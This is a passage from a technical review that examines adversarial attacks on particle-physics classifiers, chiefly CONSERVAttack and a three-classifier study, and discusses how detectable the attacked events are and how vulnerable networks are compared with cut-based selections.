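Here p and q are the fractions of events in each bin before and after, m is their average, and the sums run over the bins. D is 0 for identical histograms and 0.83 for histograms that don't overlap. For small changes, D is about 0.35 times the typical fractional change in a bin. For the two particle-physics networks in the study, D was of order 0.01, or a change of about 3% per bin.

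Ordinary gradient attacks do much worse on this criterion. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, Saala applied a χ² test to the histograms of the same 87 inputs. The p-value for PGD was 0 at each of eight attack strengths.

If the shuffle attack changed many inputs, however, anyone who looked at the correlations would notice it at once. Some attacked jets are also physically impossible, because the 87 inputs describe a jet's 30 hardest particles in order of momentum, and drawing their values independently can give the tenth particle more momentum than the second.

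A more basic problem is that an attack that redraws all 87 inputs keeps nothing of the original jet except its label, so the classifier has no right answer to find. With 100 attempts, such an attack is also very likely to succeed. If one draw in 20 falls on the other side of the decision boundary, the attack succeeds for 99.4% of events; if one in 100 does, it succeeds for 63%. The fooling ratio is more informative when the attack changes only a few inputs. Flek and colleagues found that the ratio rose with the number of inputs changed.

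The organisers of a 2025 competition used this attack to make their test jets. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (Stefanopoulos and Voskou, 2025) describes the winning network, which correctly classified about 72% of the attacked jets and 88% of the nominal ones.

### CONSERVAttack

Bechtle and colleagues published CONSERVAttack in March 2026. It tries to preserve the correlations as well as the histograms. To measure the change in the correlations it uses

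Δ = ‖C′ − C‖ / ‖C‖

where C and C′ are the correlation matrices before and after the attack, and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

For each input of each event, the attack takes the sign of the loss gradient, as FGSM does, but uses it only to choose a direction. It then lists candidate shifts in that direction, starting from a minimum size and going up in equal steps. For each candidate it calculates

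α · D + β · Δ

over the whole batch of events, and it applies the candidate with the lowest value. The weights were α = 4 and β = 1 for one task and 6.5 and 1 for the other. If every candidate would change D or Δ by more than a preset amount, the input stays as it is. The attack repeats this ten times. Once an event's predicted class has changed, the attack stops altering it but still counts it in the sample's statistics.

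The direction of the shifts fools the classifier, so this selection rule has no term for that and only picks the shift that is hardest to detect. The smallest shift isn't always the best choice, because if earlier shifts have emptied one bin, a larger shift that refills it brings the histogram closer to the original.

Testing so many candidates is feasible because each one changes a single value, so only two histogram bins and the correlations involving that input need updating.

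Bechtle and colleagues attacked two kinds of classifier. One separates Higgs bosons from background in simulated events from a public 2014 competition, and the other separates top-quark jets from W-boson jets. They trained each ten times from different random starting points and attacked every copy. On the Higgs task, they also ran a variant of the attack that preserves the statistics only in a control region.

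| Attack | Inputs | Fooling ratio | Distance D | Correlation change Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higgs | 30 | 0.89 | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | below 0.2 |
| Top versus W jets | 87 | 0.675 | 0.045 | 0.182 |
| Higgs, limits in control region only | 30 | nearly 0.8 | about 0.05 in the control region | about 0.09 in the control region |

For the variant, they searched for the single input and threshold that best separate signal from background. This input was a reconstructed mass. Events below the threshold formed the control region. For events above it, they let the attack shift inputs without limit, reasoning that physicists don't know the true distributions there.

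The fooling ratio above the threshold was close to 1, as expected when nothing limits the shifts. The ratio of nearly 0.8 for the full sample therefore depends heavily on how many events lie above the threshold, and is weak evidence about the network. The variant also gives the attack too much freedom, because a jet's momentum is no harder to measure in the signal region than in the control region.

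### Are the changes invisible?

Bechtle and colleagues describe the attacked events as virtually invisible to the usual checks. They acknowledge that D and Δ have no set threshold for statistical significance, and they judge the histograms and correlation matrices by eye.

The histograms of the Higgs task come fairly close to being preserved. A distance of 0.02 corresponds to changes of about 6% per bin, and 0.045 to about 13%. A physicist used to the 10–20% disagreements typical of flavour-tagging inputs would probably accept the 6% changes and might accept the 13% ones.

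A purely statistical test is stricter. With the 200 bins used in the attack, a χ² comparison of two independent samples would detect a distance of 0.02 at two standard deviations once each sample had about 25,000 events. A distance of 0.045 would take only about 5,000 events per sample.

A large sample makes the attack easier because each shifted event has less effect on the totals. Bechtle and colleagues report that the attack becomes unstable when data are scarce. However, a large sample also makes a given D easier to detect.

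The claim that the attack preserves correlations is harder to defend. A Δ of 0.2 understates the relative change in the correlations between different inputs, which is more than 20% overall. The diagonal entries of a correlation matrix are always 1, because each input correlates perfectly with itself. The attack cannot change these entries, but they lower Δ by increasing its denominator.

For 30 inputs whose correlations with one another are typically about 0.1, Δ = 0.2 means that a typical correlation has changed by 0.042, or 42% of its size. Erasing every correlation would bring Δ only to 0.47. If the typical correlation were 0.3, the change would be 0.07, or 24%. Between two samples of 10,000 events, chance alone would make a typical correlation differ by about 0.014. A physicist who compares the numbers could therefore notice a Δ approaching 0.2, though someone who glances at two coloured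 matrices may miss it.

The attacked Higgs inputs would also fail a simpler check, because 13 of the 30 are calculated from the other 17. One is the ratio of a lepton's transverse momentum to that of a tau particle, and both momenta are also inputs. If they are 40 and 50 GeV, the ratio must be 0.8. CONSERVAttack shifts each input separately without restoring these relations, so it can raise the ratio to 1 while leaving the momenta unchanged. No simulation error could cause this mismatch, because analysts calculate the ratio from the momenta. Recalculating the 13 inputs would expose the attack. A more realistic attack would shift only the 17 basic inputs and recalculate the other 13 from them.

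### The ring example

Bechtle and colleagues illustrate the attack with a toy problem with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Signal events form a round cloud at the origin, and background events form a ring around it, with a small overlap. The two inputs are uncorrelated in both classes. The attack altered only background events and changed the classifier's decision for 35.4% of them.

Most of the successful events had crossed from the ring into the centre. Many came from near the axes, where gaps opened in the ring. Events there are probably the easiest to move to the centre. If the ring has a radius of 3, an event at (3, 0) needs only one input changed to reach the origin, while an event at (2.1, 2.1) needs both changed.

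A ring of background events can partly collapse without changing the histograms or the correlation that are usually checked. In an eight-event example, two background events start at each of the points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3). An attack then moves four of them to the origin, where the signal is densest, and one to each of the corners (3, 3), (3, −3), (−3, 3) and (−3, −3). Before and after the attack, each input equals 3 twice, −3 twice and 0 four times, and the correlation is zero.

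CONSERVAttack couldn't carry out this exact rearrangement, because it shifts inputs only in the direction that raises the loss, and the rearrangement moves the corner events away from the signal. In the published example, the background histograms changed noticeably, although they kept their dip in the middle. Bechtle and colleagues attribute the change to having only two inputs, so that each must change a lot. Another likely reason is that they left the signal events alone, so no events moved outward to replace those that moved in.

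The example also shows that a fooling ratio can be high because the attack has moved background events to the origin, where they have the same two inputs as typical signal events. Any good classifier would call them signal, since otherwise it would misclassify the real signal events there. Each one still counts as a success for the attack because it keeps its background label.

### Why the fooling ratios are so high

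The study of three classifiers limited the changes to each event and found fooling ratios of only 2–3%. CONSERVAttack's ratios are 20 to 45 times as high, mainly because it lets a single event move very far as long as changes to other events offset the shift.

For example, the logistic classifier from the previous section gives a score of 0.89 to a signal event with jets of 150 and 75 GeV, and 0.43 to a background event with jets of 90 and 45 GeV. Each event has a muon at a pseudorapidity of 1.0. With a threshold of 0.5, both are classified correctly. Shifting every input by three standard deviations lowers the signal score only to 0.85, and both events are still classified correctly.

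Exchanging the jet momenta of the two events flips both decisions. The signal event's hardest jet loses 60 GeV, 20 times its measurement uncertainty, and the background event's hardest jet gains 60 GeV, 33 times its uncertainty. But the combined sample still contains the same two sets of inputs, so no test of it could find a difference, however many inputs it compared at once.

Comparing each class separately would reveal the exchange, but it wouldn't stop every attack of this kind. Suppose again that three inputs are each +1 or −1 and that no pairwise check reveals their relation, but their product is now +1 for signal and −1 for background. Reversing the sign of the third input gives every signal event the product of a background event, and vice versa. An ideal classifier then has a fooling ratio of 100%, although D and Δ are both zero within each class. Limits on histograms and pairwise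 correlations therefore can't guarantee a fooling ratio below 100%. Real attacks are less exact, and a second network can tell many CONSERVAttack events from nominal ones. Replacing Δ with a measure that also captures non-linear relations lowered the fooling ratio.

Flek and colleagues, nearly the same group that developed CONSERVAttack, raised the main objection two months later in the three-classifier study. They argue that without limits on each event, an attack may use changes that no realistic detector or modelling error would produce, so it is unclear whether the fooling ratio provides any information about the uncertainty of a measurement. The attack in that study therefore limits changes both to each event and to the sample as a whole.

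There is still a case for constraining only the sample as a whole. Detector resolution describes how inaccurately an instrument may measure a jet. If the simulation has the wrong theory of how quarks turn into jets, it produces the wrong mixture of jets, and measurement uncertainty doesn't limit how far those jets are from the correct ones. A cap of three standard deviations would miss many errors of this kind. But unlike CONSERVAttack's changes, these errors would not be aimed at one particular network.

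The studies that reported 2–3% and 67.5% also differ in their inputs, not only in their limits. Both separated top quarks from W bosons, but one used 12 quantities describing a whole event and the other used 87 inputs describing the particles in a jet. Testing both kinds of attack on the same network would show how much of the gap comes from the limits alone, but nobody has yet published such a test.

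## Checking whether attacked events can be told from ordinary ones

Limits on how an attack can change events don't guarantee that the changes go unnoticed, so physicists compare the attacked sample with the nominal one. They have used four checks, listed roughly from weakest to strongest: histograms, Pearson correlations, distance correlations, and a neural network trained to separate the two samples.

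### Histograms and Pearson correlations

Flek and colleagues plotted three representative inputs for each of their three tasks, before and after the attack, and report that the differences are within statistical uncertainties. Passing this check means each input, taken alone, has nearly the same distribution as before, but the check doesn't test any relations between inputs.

The check is also more lenient than it looks, because each attacked event is a modified copy of a nominal one. In a bin with 400 events, two independent samples would typically differ by about 28 events by chance, so an attack that moves 15 events out and 5 in passes easily. But the attacked and nominal samples start from the same events, so only the 20 that moved can produce a difference. If each were equally likely to move in or out, the net change would typically be about 4.5, so a net loss of 10 is fair evidence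 of a systematic drift. The usual error bars are therefore too wide for deciding whether the attack has changed the distribution, though they are right for judging whether an analyst would notice, since real and simulated collisions are independent samples.

Histograms are better at revealing unintended errors than attacks. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024) compared statistical tests on artificial distributions with 5 to 100 dimensions, and tests built from one-dimensional comparisons generally did about as well as newer multivariate ones. An attack is harder to detect because its algorithm penalises changes to these histograms.

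The Pearson correlations also stayed largely the same in the three-classifier study. This shows that the linear relation between each pair of inputs changed little, but Pearson correlation can miss a curved relation entirely. For example, if x₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and x₂ = x₁², their Pearson correlation is zero, although x₁ completely determines x₂.

### Distance correlation

Distance correlation detects such curved relations. One first tabulates the distance between every pair of events, with one table for x₁ and another for x₂. From each entry, one then subtracts the averages of its row and column, adds back the table's overall average, and measures how closely the two tables agree. The result is zero only if the inputs are independent. In the example with the square, it is 0.56.

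Bechtle and colleagues built a version of CONSERVAttack that preserves distance correlations instead of Pearson correlations. This version needs far more computing because it must go through all pairs of inputs and all pairs of events again for each candidate shift. With 30 inputs and 1,000 events, that takes about 900 million steps, compared with 30 for the original attack.

They therefore had only 2,500 attacked Higgs events for training a detector network and 1,000 for testing it. For a fair comparison, they repeated the Pearson version with the same number of events. The stricter distance-correlation constraint substantially lowered the attack's fooling ratio, but the detector separated both kinds of attacked events from nominal ones about equally well. This result is provisional because the detector's AUC was still rising as the training sample grew.

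An attack could preserve every distance correlation exactly and still change the sample. Distance correlation ignores the direction of a relation. If x₂ = x₁ becomes x₂ = −x₁, the distance correlation stays at 1 while the Pearson correlation goes from 1 to −1, so checking both is safer. The attack also compares inputs only two at a time, so it can alter relations among three inputs, such as the product of three signs described earlier, in which every pair is independent.

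### A network trained to separate the samples

A neural network can look for relations among any number of inputs at once. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a test that labels one sample 0 and the other 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on part of the mixture, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If both samples come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

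In principle, no check is stronger than training a classifier to tell attacked events from ordinary ones. *CaloDREAM* (2024), a paper on simulating particle showers, notes that a properly trained classifier learns the ratio of the two samples' probability densities, which is the most powerful quantity for telling them apart. In practice, passing this check shows only that a particular network could not separate the samples with the data it had.

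To try to tell attacked events from ordinary ones, Flek and colleagues used a network with the same design as the classifier under attack. Its AUC for distinguishing nominal top-quark-pair events from their attacked copies was 0.495 ± 0.002. For the other two tasks, they report only that the AUC was close to 0.5.

The published value of 0.495 is 2.5 times the stated uncertainty below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the network's outputs would give 0.505. Memorisation could cause the low value. If a nominal event is in the training set and its attacked copy is in the test set, the network may classify the copy as nominal because it resembles the memorised event. Flek and colleagues say they split both samples in the same way, which should prevent this.

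A control test would help to explain the value. *Shower Shapes and Data-Driven Simulation Studies using a Highly Granular Crystal ECAL* (2026) includes one. Its classifiers separated real particle showers from those generated by two methods with AUCs of 0.573 and 0.550. In the control, a classifier trained to separate two random halves of the real data reached 0.500 ± 0.012, which is what the procedure gives when there is no difference to find.

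### How much an AUC near 0.5 can hide

The attacked events must differ in some way from the nominal ones, because the attack lowered the top-quark classifier's AUC by 0.027. The AUC depends only on how the classifier's scores are distributed for signal and for background, and those distributions would not have changed if the attack had left the distribution of events in each class exactly as it was.

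This drop sets a minimum size for the difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set of events. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Because the AUC is itself a probability, changing the signal distribution by a total variation distance T_S can change it by at most T_S, and the same holds for the background distance T_B. Therefore

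T_S + T_B ≥ 0.027

and at least one of the two distances is 0.0135 or more.

Suppose it is exactly 0.0135. Then some set of events contains 1.35 percentage points more of one sample than of the other. Selecting that set gives a point on the ideal separator's ROC curve that lies 0.0135 above the diagonal, a gap that *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) calls the Youden index. The ideal curve never falls below the two straight lines joining this point to the corners of the plot, and the area under those lines is

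½ + 0.0135/2 = 0.50675

An ideal separator would therefore reach an AUC of at least about 0.507 in one of the classes. If the whole change were in one class, the minimum AUC there would be 0.5135, and the AUC in the other class could be exactly 0.5. The published test covered only signal events, so background events may have been easier to separate.

The test could easily have missed a difference this small. If half of the 100,000 simulated events were top-quark events, the test set contained about 5,000 of them and 5,000 attacked copies. *Mimic and Classify* (2018) quotes a standard result that the best possible classifier has an error rate of ½ − T/2, so its accuracy here would be 50.7%. The formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives a classifier with that accuracy a 38% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An 80% chance would require about 34,000 test events.

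These figures assume independent events. Pairing events with their copies reduces the noise, but a real network will fall short of the ideal because it must also learn the faint pattern from limited data. The test therefore shows that any difference is small but does not rule one out. Flek and colleagues write that the attack changes higher-order and non-linear correlations.

In image research, a test based on the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of many functions of the data, was at first too weak to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the test's generic measure of similarity with one based on a trained network's internal features, tuned the new measure, and found the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in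 *USAD*, report that a test of this improved kind detected 91% of batches of 100 attacked images but only 59% of batches of 20.

### Shifts that cancel in a pooled sample

Flek and colleagues say elsewhere that the networks trained to tell attacked events from ordinary ones did no better than guessing "when combining classes". This claim is weaker than the result for signal alone, because opposite shifts in the two classes can cancel, as in the earlier exchange of jet momenta.

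Suppose a classifier accepts 60 of 100 signal events and 12 of 100 background events. An attack then swaps the feature values of three accepted signal events with those of three rejected background events. The classifier now accepts only 57 signal events, along with 15 background events. But the pooled sample is unchanged, with 72 accepted events as before, so even an ideal separator of attacked and original samples would have an AUC of 0.5.

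A test on the pooled sample therefore cannot limit how much an attack degrades the classifier. If every signal event swapped places with a background event, the pool would be unchanged, but the top-quark classifier's AUC would drop from 0.842 to 0.158.

Real collisions have no labels, so analysts can only compare them with signal and background pooled. However, the cancellation happens only for certain proportions of signal and background. In a control region with 95% background, the same attack would raise the share of events the classifier accepts from 14.4% to 17.1%. In a sample of 10,000 events, that increase would be seven times the statistical uncertainty.

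Analysts would probably see this change in the histogram of the classifier's scores. Bechtle and colleagues mention that physicists typically compare this histogram between data and simulation in validation regions, which serve a similar purpose to control regions. Because the AUC depends only on the scores, the total-variation argument implies that the score distribution of at least one class changed by at least 0.0135.

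Nachman and Shimmin's attack guarded against this, but CONSERVAttack and the attack in the three-classifier study don't constrain the scores. Even so, analysts might not act on the 19% rise in the accepted count, because they already accept some disagreements at least that large in flavour-tagging inputs. They would also miss an error that exists only in the signal region.

### The adversarial detector

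A separating network gives the opposite result for CONSERVAttack. Bechtle and colleagues trained an adversarial detector, with the same layers as the classifier, on nominal events and on attacked events that had fooled the classifier. They applied it to grey-box attacks from the other runs and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier and the detector didn't flag it. On the Higgs task, the detector cut the fooling ratio to about 0.05–0.08. Similar grey-box attacks fooled undefended Higgs classifiers about 70% of the time, so the detector probably caught around nine in ten of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

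A small network can thus quite easily recognise attacked events that look normal in histograms and correlation matrices. Bechtle and colleagues conclude that the detector uses complex, non-linear relations among the inputs. On the Higgs task it may also have used a much simpler clue, since the attack leaves the 13 calculated inputs inconsistent with the other 17. A detector that relied on this inconsistency would be useless for finding simulation errors. Training the detector on attacked events with those 13 inputs recalculated would show how much it relies on the inconsistency.

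When used as a defence, the detector also rejects some nominal events, which the corrected fooling ratio doesn't take into account. In the ring example, the detector caught 56.8% of the attacked events, which lowered the ratio from 0.354 to 0.354 × (1 − 0.568) = 0.153. It also rejected 21.2% of the nominal events, because many attacked events lie among the signal. A detector that flagged every event would therefore get the best possible corrected ratio, zero. Losing 21.2% of both signal and background would reduce the expected significance, S/√B, by 11%.

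Bechtle and colleagues call the loss of nominal events on their main tasks negligible. But on the task of separating top-quark jets from W-boson jets, the detectors rejected about 20% of nominal events at strict thresholds.

#### Nominal events and real collisions

Several of the ten detectors trained to identify attacked events flagged some of the same nominal events. If the detectors' errors were random, the number of flags per event would follow a binomial distribution. Bechtle and colleagues found significantly more events with two, three or four flags than expected from that distribution, and concluded that some simulated events consistently resemble attacked ones.

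That is probably true, but it doesn't mean the simulation is wrong for those events. The binomial prediction assumes that all nominal events are equally easy to recognise, which is rarely true of any classifier. If each detector had a 10% chance of flagging each event, 1.1% of events would get exactly four flags. If the chance were 5% for half the events and 15% for the other half, 2.1% would.

The same detectors were run on real collisions from a muon-selected dataset that CMS recorded in 2012. Although they were trained only on simulation, on average they accepted nearly the same fraction of real events as of simulated nominal events, around 80% at strict thresholds. Results varied more between detectors on real data. Bechtle and colleagues infer that real events resembling attacked ones probably cannot be the only reason classifiers do worse on real data than in simulation.

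This result is reassuring only about simulation errors that resemble the changes CONSERVAttack makes. The detectors learned to recognise those changes and could miss errors that look different. The real sample also contains its own mixture of processes, so equal averages don't show that the detectors treat real and simulated top-quark jets alike.

### What happens when the detector is attacked

Bechtle and colleagues aimed their attacks only at the classifiers and did not try to avoid changes that the detector could recognise. Machine-learning researchers have found that detectors usually do much worse when an attack targets them as well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten of the detection methods they tested. One was a separate network trained much like the CONSERVAttack detector. It caught 98% of attacked images of handwritten digits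 when the attack targeted only the classifier, and none when the attack targeted both networks. The changes to the images were only about 10% larger in the second case.

There is a theoretical reason to expect this. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector that handles every change up to a certain size can build a classifier that withstands changes half as large. When the detector flags an input, the new classifier searches for a nearby input that the detector accepts and uses that input's class. The search may take impractically long, but the result means reliable detection isn't an easy way to avoid the problem of robust classification. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed performance implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time.

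Training a detector against attacks on itself helps only partly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did this for three sets of images in *Learning to Verify*. Between 51% and 57% of successful attacks of the type used in training still got past the detector. For a type not used in training, the share ranged from 38% to 96%, depending on the images. Zhou and colleagues report better results against an attack aimed at their own method, but their method tests whole batches of images instead of single ones.

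These failures matter less if physicists only want to flag suspicious events, because a simulation error does not adapt to a detector. They matter more for the claim that the detector lowers the upper bound on a classifier's uncertainty. To support that claim, physicists would have to attack the classifier and the detector together and show that the fooling ratio stays low.

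## How much the attacks change decisions, and which events they change

The attack on the three classifiers has tighter limits than CONSERVAttack, so its results are the closest to the effect an unnoticed simulation error might have. It lowered the AUC by 0.010 to 0.027. The setup of the three tests determines whether these drops are evidence that large networks are fragile and cut-based selections are safe.

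### The three benchmarks

Flek and colleagues simulated proton collisions at 13 TeV with Pythia and passed them through Delphes, a fast, simplified detector simulation. They used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training and 10% for testing. They repeated the training with new starting points and data splits.

- **Top quarks versus W bosons.** The dataset has 100,000 events, each with several jets and one isolated electron or muon. The network is the plainest of the three, with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units and about 7,000 parameters.
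- **Quark versus gluon jets.** The dataset has 50,000 jets produced alongside a W or Z boson, weighted so that both kinds have the same momentum spectrum. The network links each track to its nearest neighbours in angle, combines information along those links three times and averages over the tracks. It has about 100,000 parameters.
- **Missing transverse energy.** The dataset has 150,000 events in which a W boson decays to a muon and an invisible neutrino. The network is a transformer, which updates its description of each track using all the other tracks. It has about 400,000 parameters.

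After training on nominal events only, the networks performed as follows:

| Task | AUC, nominal | AUC, attacked | Drop | Efficiency, nominal | Efficiency, attacked | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.842 | 0.815 | 0.027 ± 0.001 | 0.600 | 0.580 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| Quark–gluon | 0.704 | 0.692 | 0.012 ± 0.003 | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.013 ± 0.003 |
| Missing energy | 0.668 | 0.658 | 0.010 ± 0.004 | 0.490 | 0.480 | 0.011 ± 0.004 |

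The signal efficiencies are measured at the background rejection of each task's cut-based selection, which is 87.6%, 49.1% and 74.7% respectively. With the background fixed, expected significance falls in proportion to signal efficiency, so these attacks would reduce it by 3.3%, 1.6% and 2.2%. Nachman and Shimmin's attack, which had looser limits, reduced it by about 25%.

Keeping the rejection fixed also makes the damage look smaller than it would be in practice. The attack raises the scores of background events, so the threshold has to go up to reject the same share of them. Analysts who didn't know about the error would keep the old threshold and let in extra background as well.

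Flek and colleagues also tested the top-quark network against the version of the attack with a margin term adapted from Carlini and Wagner. It lowered the efficiency by 0.028 ± 0.005 and the AUC by 0.020 ± 0.001. The efficiency drop agrees with that from the first version within statistical uncertainty. The two AUC drops differ by 0.007, about five times their combined uncertainty, although Flek and colleagues describe this difference too as within statistical uncertainties.

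The loss terms may explain this difference, because only cross-entropy keeps pushing events that are already clearly wrong, which lowers the AUC without changing any decisions. The limits also differed slightly, because the margin version treats any input smaller than 1 as if it were 1 when it calculates the uncertainty. Angles close to zero could therefore move further. (As printed, the margin term would reward correct classifications. Since the performance fell, the code presumably had the opposite sign.)

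### Events near the threshold

For the top-quark, quark–gluon and missing-energy networks, Flek and colleagues found that most events misclassified because of the attack were close to the decision threshold. To estimate how close, suppose the top-quark network's scores, on a suitable scale, form two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, one for signal and one for background. The drop in AUC from 0.842 to 0.815 then means that the distance between the centres fell from 1.42 to 1.27, so the attack moved each curve about 0.075 toward the other.

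With a threshold halfway between the curves, this shift changes 2.4% of the decisions, all for events whose original scores were within 0.075 of the threshold. This agrees well with the published fooling ratios of 2–3%. At the stricter threshold used for the efficiency, the model predicts a drop of 0.059, but the measured drop is 0.020, so the attack evidently didn't shift all scores equally.

The network's decisions are also least reliable for events near the threshold. If the two classes are equally common and the threshold is at a probability of 0.5, a well-calibrated network classifies only about half of these events correctly. Flipping those decisions without regard to the true class would barely change accuracy, because about as many would become right as wrong. The attack lowers accuracy because it uses the true labels to push signal scores down and background scores up.

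Many real errors would not separate the classes in this way. For example, if a calibration error lowered every jet's momentum by 1%, most scores in both classes would probably fall. The number of events above a fixed threshold would change, but the AUC might hardly move.

### Aligned and random shifts

The attack moves events across the threshold by shifting many inputs slightly so that every shift pushes the score in the same direction. As in the earlier example with 184 inputs, if D inputs each change the score by one unit, the changes add up to D units when they have the same sign, but typically to only √D units when their signs are random. For the top-quark network's 12 inputs, the total is 12 units with matching signs and about 3.5 with random ones. Random shifts would all push the score in the harmful direction for only one event in 4,096.

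The factor of √D is a maximum, reached only when all inputs have equal effects within their limits. The limits in this study are much tighter for angles than for momenta, so nearly all of the change in h in the earlier logistic example came from the two jets. Their contributions of 0.12 each add up to 0.24 when aligned, but typically give 0.17 with random signs. The ratio is √2, the value for two equal inputs. If the top-quark network depends mainly on the momenta of its two jets and its lepton, aligned shifts would be about √3, or 1.7, times as effective as random ones.

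The difference in accuracy is much larger than one would expect from these ratios, because random shifts move events across the threshold in both directions. Suppose the signal events near the threshold are evenly spread, with 100 per unit of score. With 12 equal inputs, aligned shifts move 1,200 signal events below the threshold. Random shifts move about 140 below it and about 140 others above it, so the efficiency stays the same.

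In the bell-curve model, random shifts would slightly widen both curves without moving their centres. If aligned shifts were 1.7 times as effective, random shifts of the same size would lower the AUC by about 0.0002. That is less than a hundredth of the measured drop of 0.027, and too small for the study to detect.

Flek and colleagues don't report a control that keeps the size of every shift the attack made but chooses its sign at random, though one would be easy to run. If the AUC hardly changed with random signs, nearly all of the drop under attack would come from aiming the shifts at this particular network. Stein and colleagues ran a side test with random noise, but the noise was nominally 20 times as large as their attack's shifts, so the two are hard to compare.

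Research on image classifiers supports the general rule. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that to change a linear classifier's decision, a shift in a random direction must be about √D times as long as the shortest shift that does so. The same holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough, and the paper's tests on image networks agreed with the theory.

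They also studied an intermediate case, in which an attacker may choose the worst shift but only within m randomly chosen directions. To change the decision, that shift has to be about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest one that would. This may be a better model of simulation errors, which often have a few physical causes that each change many inputs. With 600 inputs and six causes, the worst combination has to be about 10 times as long as a fully aimed attack, compared with about 24 times for a shift in one random direction. An unlucky combination of ordinary errors could therefore be more harmful than random noise of the same size.

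Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared attacks with random shifts on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each. A small attack could change the decision for about 90% of the test images. For each of these images, they tried 2,000 random shifts up to five times as long as the successful attack. At least one random shift changed the decision for only 2.6% of these images. With shifts up to ten times as long, the figure was 41%.

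This result may not carry over to collider events. Sutton and colleagues show that the gap depends on typical inputs lying some distance from the decision boundary. Their networks classified about 96% of the test photographs correctly. In the three physics tasks, signal and background overlap heavily, so many events lie almost on the boundary. Random shifts would probably change the decisions for some of these events too, which would raise the fooling ratio without lowering the AUC much.

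### Did the smallest network suffer most?

The network with 7,000 parameters had the largest drops and the one with 400,000 had the smallest. Flek and colleagues suggest that the small network relies on a few dominant quantities, with no others to compensate when those shift. The larger networks combine information from many tracks, so a small change to each track has less effect on their output.

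Random shifts are diluted because they average out over many tracks. Aligned shifts add up, so more inputs should generally help the attacker. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard designs, the effect of aligned shifts on the loss of an untrained network grows as the square root of the number of inputs, though training may change this.

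Bechtle and colleagues, a group with many of the same members, use the opposite argument to explain why CONSERVAttack fooled the classifier on only 35% of background events in the ring example. They write that with two inputs, the attack cannot spread its changes over many features. Their fooling ratios were higher for the tasks with 30 and 87 inputs, but highest for the task with 30, so the number of inputs cannot be the only factor.

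The quark–gluon network may have few tracks on which to base its decisions. Its input has room for 50 tracks, but the cut-based selection for this task accepts only jets with three tracks or fewer, and it accepts more than half of both quark and gluon jets. If the printed threshold is right, most jets therefore have at most 15 numbers that the attack can change, since the charge is fixed. The unused track slots are filled with zeros, which the attack cannot change because their uncertainty is zero. The limit of 15 is close to the top-quark network's 12 inputs.

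The attack on the largest network was also weaker, because it took fewer and smaller steps. If the steps are in units of σ, no input could move by more than 0.3σ, compared with 0.8σ in the other two tasks. Some of the uncertainties were larger than in those tasks, but no momentum component could change by more than 1.2%, and one of the three could change by at most 0.03%. The limit for transverse momenta in the other tasks was 1.6%.

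The top-quark network had the most accuracy to lose, so a fairer comparison is the share of its AUC above 0.5 that each network lost. This share was 7.9% for top quarks, 5.9% for quark and gluon jets, and 6.0% for missing energy. The uncertainties on the last two are about 1.5 and 2.4 percentage points, so the three networks may well have lost equal shares.

The trend with network size is therefore weak evidence that size itself affects vulnerability. The networks rank in the same order by accuracy, and Stein and colleagues found that a single tagger became more vulnerable as its accuracy improved during training. To separate these explanations, physicists would have to train networks of several sizes on the same task and attack them under the same limits.

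### Are cut-based selections immune?

Flek and colleagues applied their cut-based selections to the same attacked events and found little or no change. They conclude that cuts are inherently less sensitive because they use a few independent thresholds, while a network has a complicated boundary fitted to details of the simulation. But the attack used the networks' gradients and was not designed to change the cuts' decisions.

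An attack aimed at the cuts would be simple. The top-quark selection requires the hardest jet to have more than 60 GeV. A 61 GeV jet has an uncertainty of 2%, or 1.22 GeV, so a downward shift of 1/1.22 = 0.82σ is enough to make it fail the cut. With the full allowance of 3σ, an attack could reject any event whose hardest jet is below 63.8 GeV. If 1% of all signal events passed the selection with their hardest jet in each 1 GeV interval just above the cut, this attack would lower the efficiency by 3.8 percentage points, more than the network lost. Shifts limited to 0.8σ would lower it by about 1 point.

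The real number could be smaller, because few events may lie close to this selection's boundary. The selection also requires more than two jets. If this count includes only jets above 40 GeV, as the network's input does, every accepted event has at least three such jets. The separate requirement that the second jet exceed 40 GeV is then redundant, and few events with three such jets may have a hardest jet just above 60 GeV. The study lists no uncertainty for the jet count, so the attack probably left it unchanged.

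One of the stranger cuts in the quark–gluon selection requires p_TD to be below 2.5. p_TD is the square root of the sum of the squared track momenta, divided by the sum of the momenta. It can never exceed 1, so every jet passes. Another cut requires the girth, a measure of the jet's width, to be above 0.1 or above 0.5, which is equivalent to above 0.1. Quark jets tend to be narrower than gluon jets, so this cut appears to be in the wrong direction. The thresholds may apply to rescaled quantities, or the printed values may be wrong.

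Whatever the cause, the selection barely works. It accepts 57.1% of quark jets and rejects 49.1% of gluon jets. Since a selection gives only two possible scores, accept or reject, its AUC is the average of these two numbers: 0.531. This makes it possible to compare the cuts with the networks on the same scale:

| Task | Network: AUC above 0.5 | Network: share lost | Cuts: AUC above 0.5 | Cuts: share lost |
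|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks | 0.342 | 8% | 0.135 | 0% |
| Quark–gluon | 0.204 | 6% | 0.031 | 24% |
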